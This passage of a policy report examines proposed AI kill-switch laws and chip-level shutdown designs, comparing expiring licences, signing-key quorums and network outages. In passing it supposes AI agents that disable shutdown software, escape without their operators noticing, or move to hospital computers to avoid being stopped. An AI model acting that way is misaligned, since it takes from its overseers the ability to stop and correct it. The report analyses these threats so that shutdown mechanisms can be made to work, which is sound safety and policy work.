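The definitions would appear to exclude a model that a company used only internally, however capable it was, and a model from a company that earned too little. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule. A company also cannot shut down copies of its model that other people have downloaded.

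### Other proposals, and the absence of hardware

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more House bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the standards institute NIST develop guidelines for controlling AI agents, and Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. A Georgetown University analysis from November lists Senate bill 5417 among the proposals to require AI kill switches.

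California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September. It revives an idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order does not itself require a shutoff. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers and lists a mandatory emergency shutoff and independent inspectors inside AI companies among the ideas under consideration.

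The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that superintelligent systems created in the US would overwhelm the UK even if it had one. A British switch could shut down machines in Britain or cut off British customers' access, but it could not stop a model running abroad.

Neither the House's AI Kill Switch Act nor California's order requires hardware enforcement. The House bill specifies what a company must be able to do but not how, so an ordinary software control would satisfy it. Officials would confirm a shutdown through audits, data from the system or a site visit. This arrangement may be enough when the company cooperates and its software still works, but it would be a poor defence against an AI system that had already disabled that software. The bill does include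 sabotage of a shutdown among the incidents it covers.

### Where a chip-level stop fits

The Georgetown analysis explains why lawmakers might leave the method open. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe several places where someone could intervene, from the power supply to the software through which an AI acts. The person who controls each place may not be the model's developer or owner. Each also allows both narrow and broad stops, which can be illustrated as follows:

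| Where | Who could act | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | The company offering the model | Suspend one account | Cut off all users |
| Network | A network or cloud operator | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Chip | The data centre, or whoever signs the licences | Stop one accelerator | Refuse licences to every accelerator |
| Data centre | The site's operator | Disconnect one rack | Cut power to the site |

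Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing measures that fit the incident. Blocking an account or an address may be enough to stop a criminal from using a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, officials may need several broader measures and cooperation from multiple organisations. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident began, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

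A chip licence is badly suited to a fast-moving incident. A chip with a week-long licence could run for almost a week after the authoriser decides to refuse renewal, whereas a company can suspend an account in seconds. A chip-level stop is also imprecise, because one accelerator may serve many customers at once. But it doesn't need the owner's cooperation, so it makes most sense for smuggled chips or those held by a government that has broken a treaty.

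### Stolen and lost keys

An "off" command would act faster than an expiring licence, but the two fail in opposite ways.

| | A thief copies the signing key | Someone destroys the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Off" command | The thief can stop every chip | Nobody can stop any chip |
| Expiring licence | The thief can keep forbidden chips running | Every chip stops when its licence runs out |

Nvidia's warning applies most directly to the top left of the table, where one theft could disable data centres around the world. Expiring licences avoid that danger because the rightful authoriser can still sign licences after a theft, but they make losing a key much more serious.

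Suppose the authoriser keeps backups, and each place that stores a copy has a 2% chance of losing it and a 2% chance of letting a thief copy it. Using three places instead of one reduces the chance of losing every copy from 2% to 0.0008%, but raises the chance of at least one theft from 2% to almost 6%.

Separate keys for each batch of chips make failures smaller but more frequent. If a single key controls every chip, a 1% chance of losing it is a 1% chance that they all stop. If 20 equal batches each have their own key with the same chance of loss, the chance that at least one batch stops is 18%. On average, 1% of the chips stop either way. Many small failures are easier to survive than one worldwide failure, but the authoriser must guard 20 keys.

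Designers could also let chips accept a replacement key. This would help if a key were stolen or lost, but whoever could authorise the replacement would then have ultimate control over the chips.

### Quorums and coerced key-holders

A quorum requires several independent holders to sign each licence, as in the five-of-seven rule that Petrie and colleagues suggest for flexHEG's firmware. Suppose each holder's key has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss over the life of a chip, and that these events are independent:

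| Signatures required | Thefts needed to forge a licence | Losses needed to stop every chip | Chance of forgery | Chance of a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | Under 0.0000001% | 30% |

A holder who refuses to sign has the same effect as one who has lost the key. Under the five-of-seven rule, a government that could coerce three holders could therefore stop every chip, although it would need five to license a forbidden one. In general, if a licence needs k signatures from n holders:

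holders needed to issue a licence = k

holders needed to block one = n − k + 1

The number of holders needed to forge a licence and the number needed to stop the chip by withholding signatures always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of holders. With seven holders, requiring one more person for a forgery means that a malicious shutdown takes one fewer. Guillotine avoids part of this conflict by setting different thresholds for tightening and relaxing its controls. A licence has only one threshold, because the chip stops when too few holders sign.

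Adding holders raises both numbers but makes signing slower. Spreading the holders across countries also helps, because if no country had more than two of the seven, no government could block licences by coercing only the holders on its own territory. Allied governments could still block them by acting together.

A quorum relies on each holder making a separate judgement. That would be unrealistic for Petrie's security blocks, which need so many licences that the holders' computers would have to sign them automatically. If those computers all used the same software, one flaw could give an attacker every signature. People could review exceptions and changes to the rules, but not each licence.

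### When an attacker cuts the network

An attacker can also stop licensed chips without using a key, by cutting the link to the authoriser or flooding its servers until the existing licences run out. The usual response is to make licences last longer.

Suppose a licence lasts 14 days and a chip renews it every day. If the network fails just before a renewal, the chip has 13 days left. If the authoriser decides to stop the chip just after a renewal, it can run for another 14 days. Any licence long enough to keep a permitted chip running through a long outage also means that a chip can run for at least that long after the authoriser decides to stop it.

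The authoriser could give hospitals 90-day licences and large training clusters one-day licences. It would then have to verify what each owner does with its chips, since an owner planning forbidden work would have a reason to pose as a hospital. Couriers could deliver licences on storage devices, as Petrie proposes, but may be too slow for one-day licences.

### A valid order that causes harm

Even with secure keys and a working network, an official can order a shutdown by mistake or for political reasons. If a hospital uses a commercial model to prioritise scans and a power company uses the same model to forecast demand, a shutdown aimed at one dangerous agent could cut off both.

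Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company that runs the model would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a rejection. If the company used all 48 hours, a hospital that uses the model could be without it for a week before the company got an answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives the hospital no right of appeal.

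Suspending the order during an appeal would protect the hospital but let a dangerous system keep running. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but not when issuing each emergency order. Even so, an order that blacked out a city would be hard to defend as proportionate.

The bill also suggests milder measures for those rules, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving an essential service to an earlier version. A slowed model can still do harm, and the earlier version might share the fault that prompted the order. A licence that only permits or stops a chip could not support most of these measures, but circuits like Princeton's, which slow a GPU, could support the first.

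Exempting hospitals and power companies would prevent some wrongful shutdowns, but it would also give an escaped agent a reason to move to their computers. A better protection is a backup that runs on separate machines and does not depend on the same model, much as Simplex keeps a simple controller in reserve. Someone has to pay for the backup and test it regularly, because a hospital that has never worked without its AI system may be unable to do so when a shutdown order arrives.
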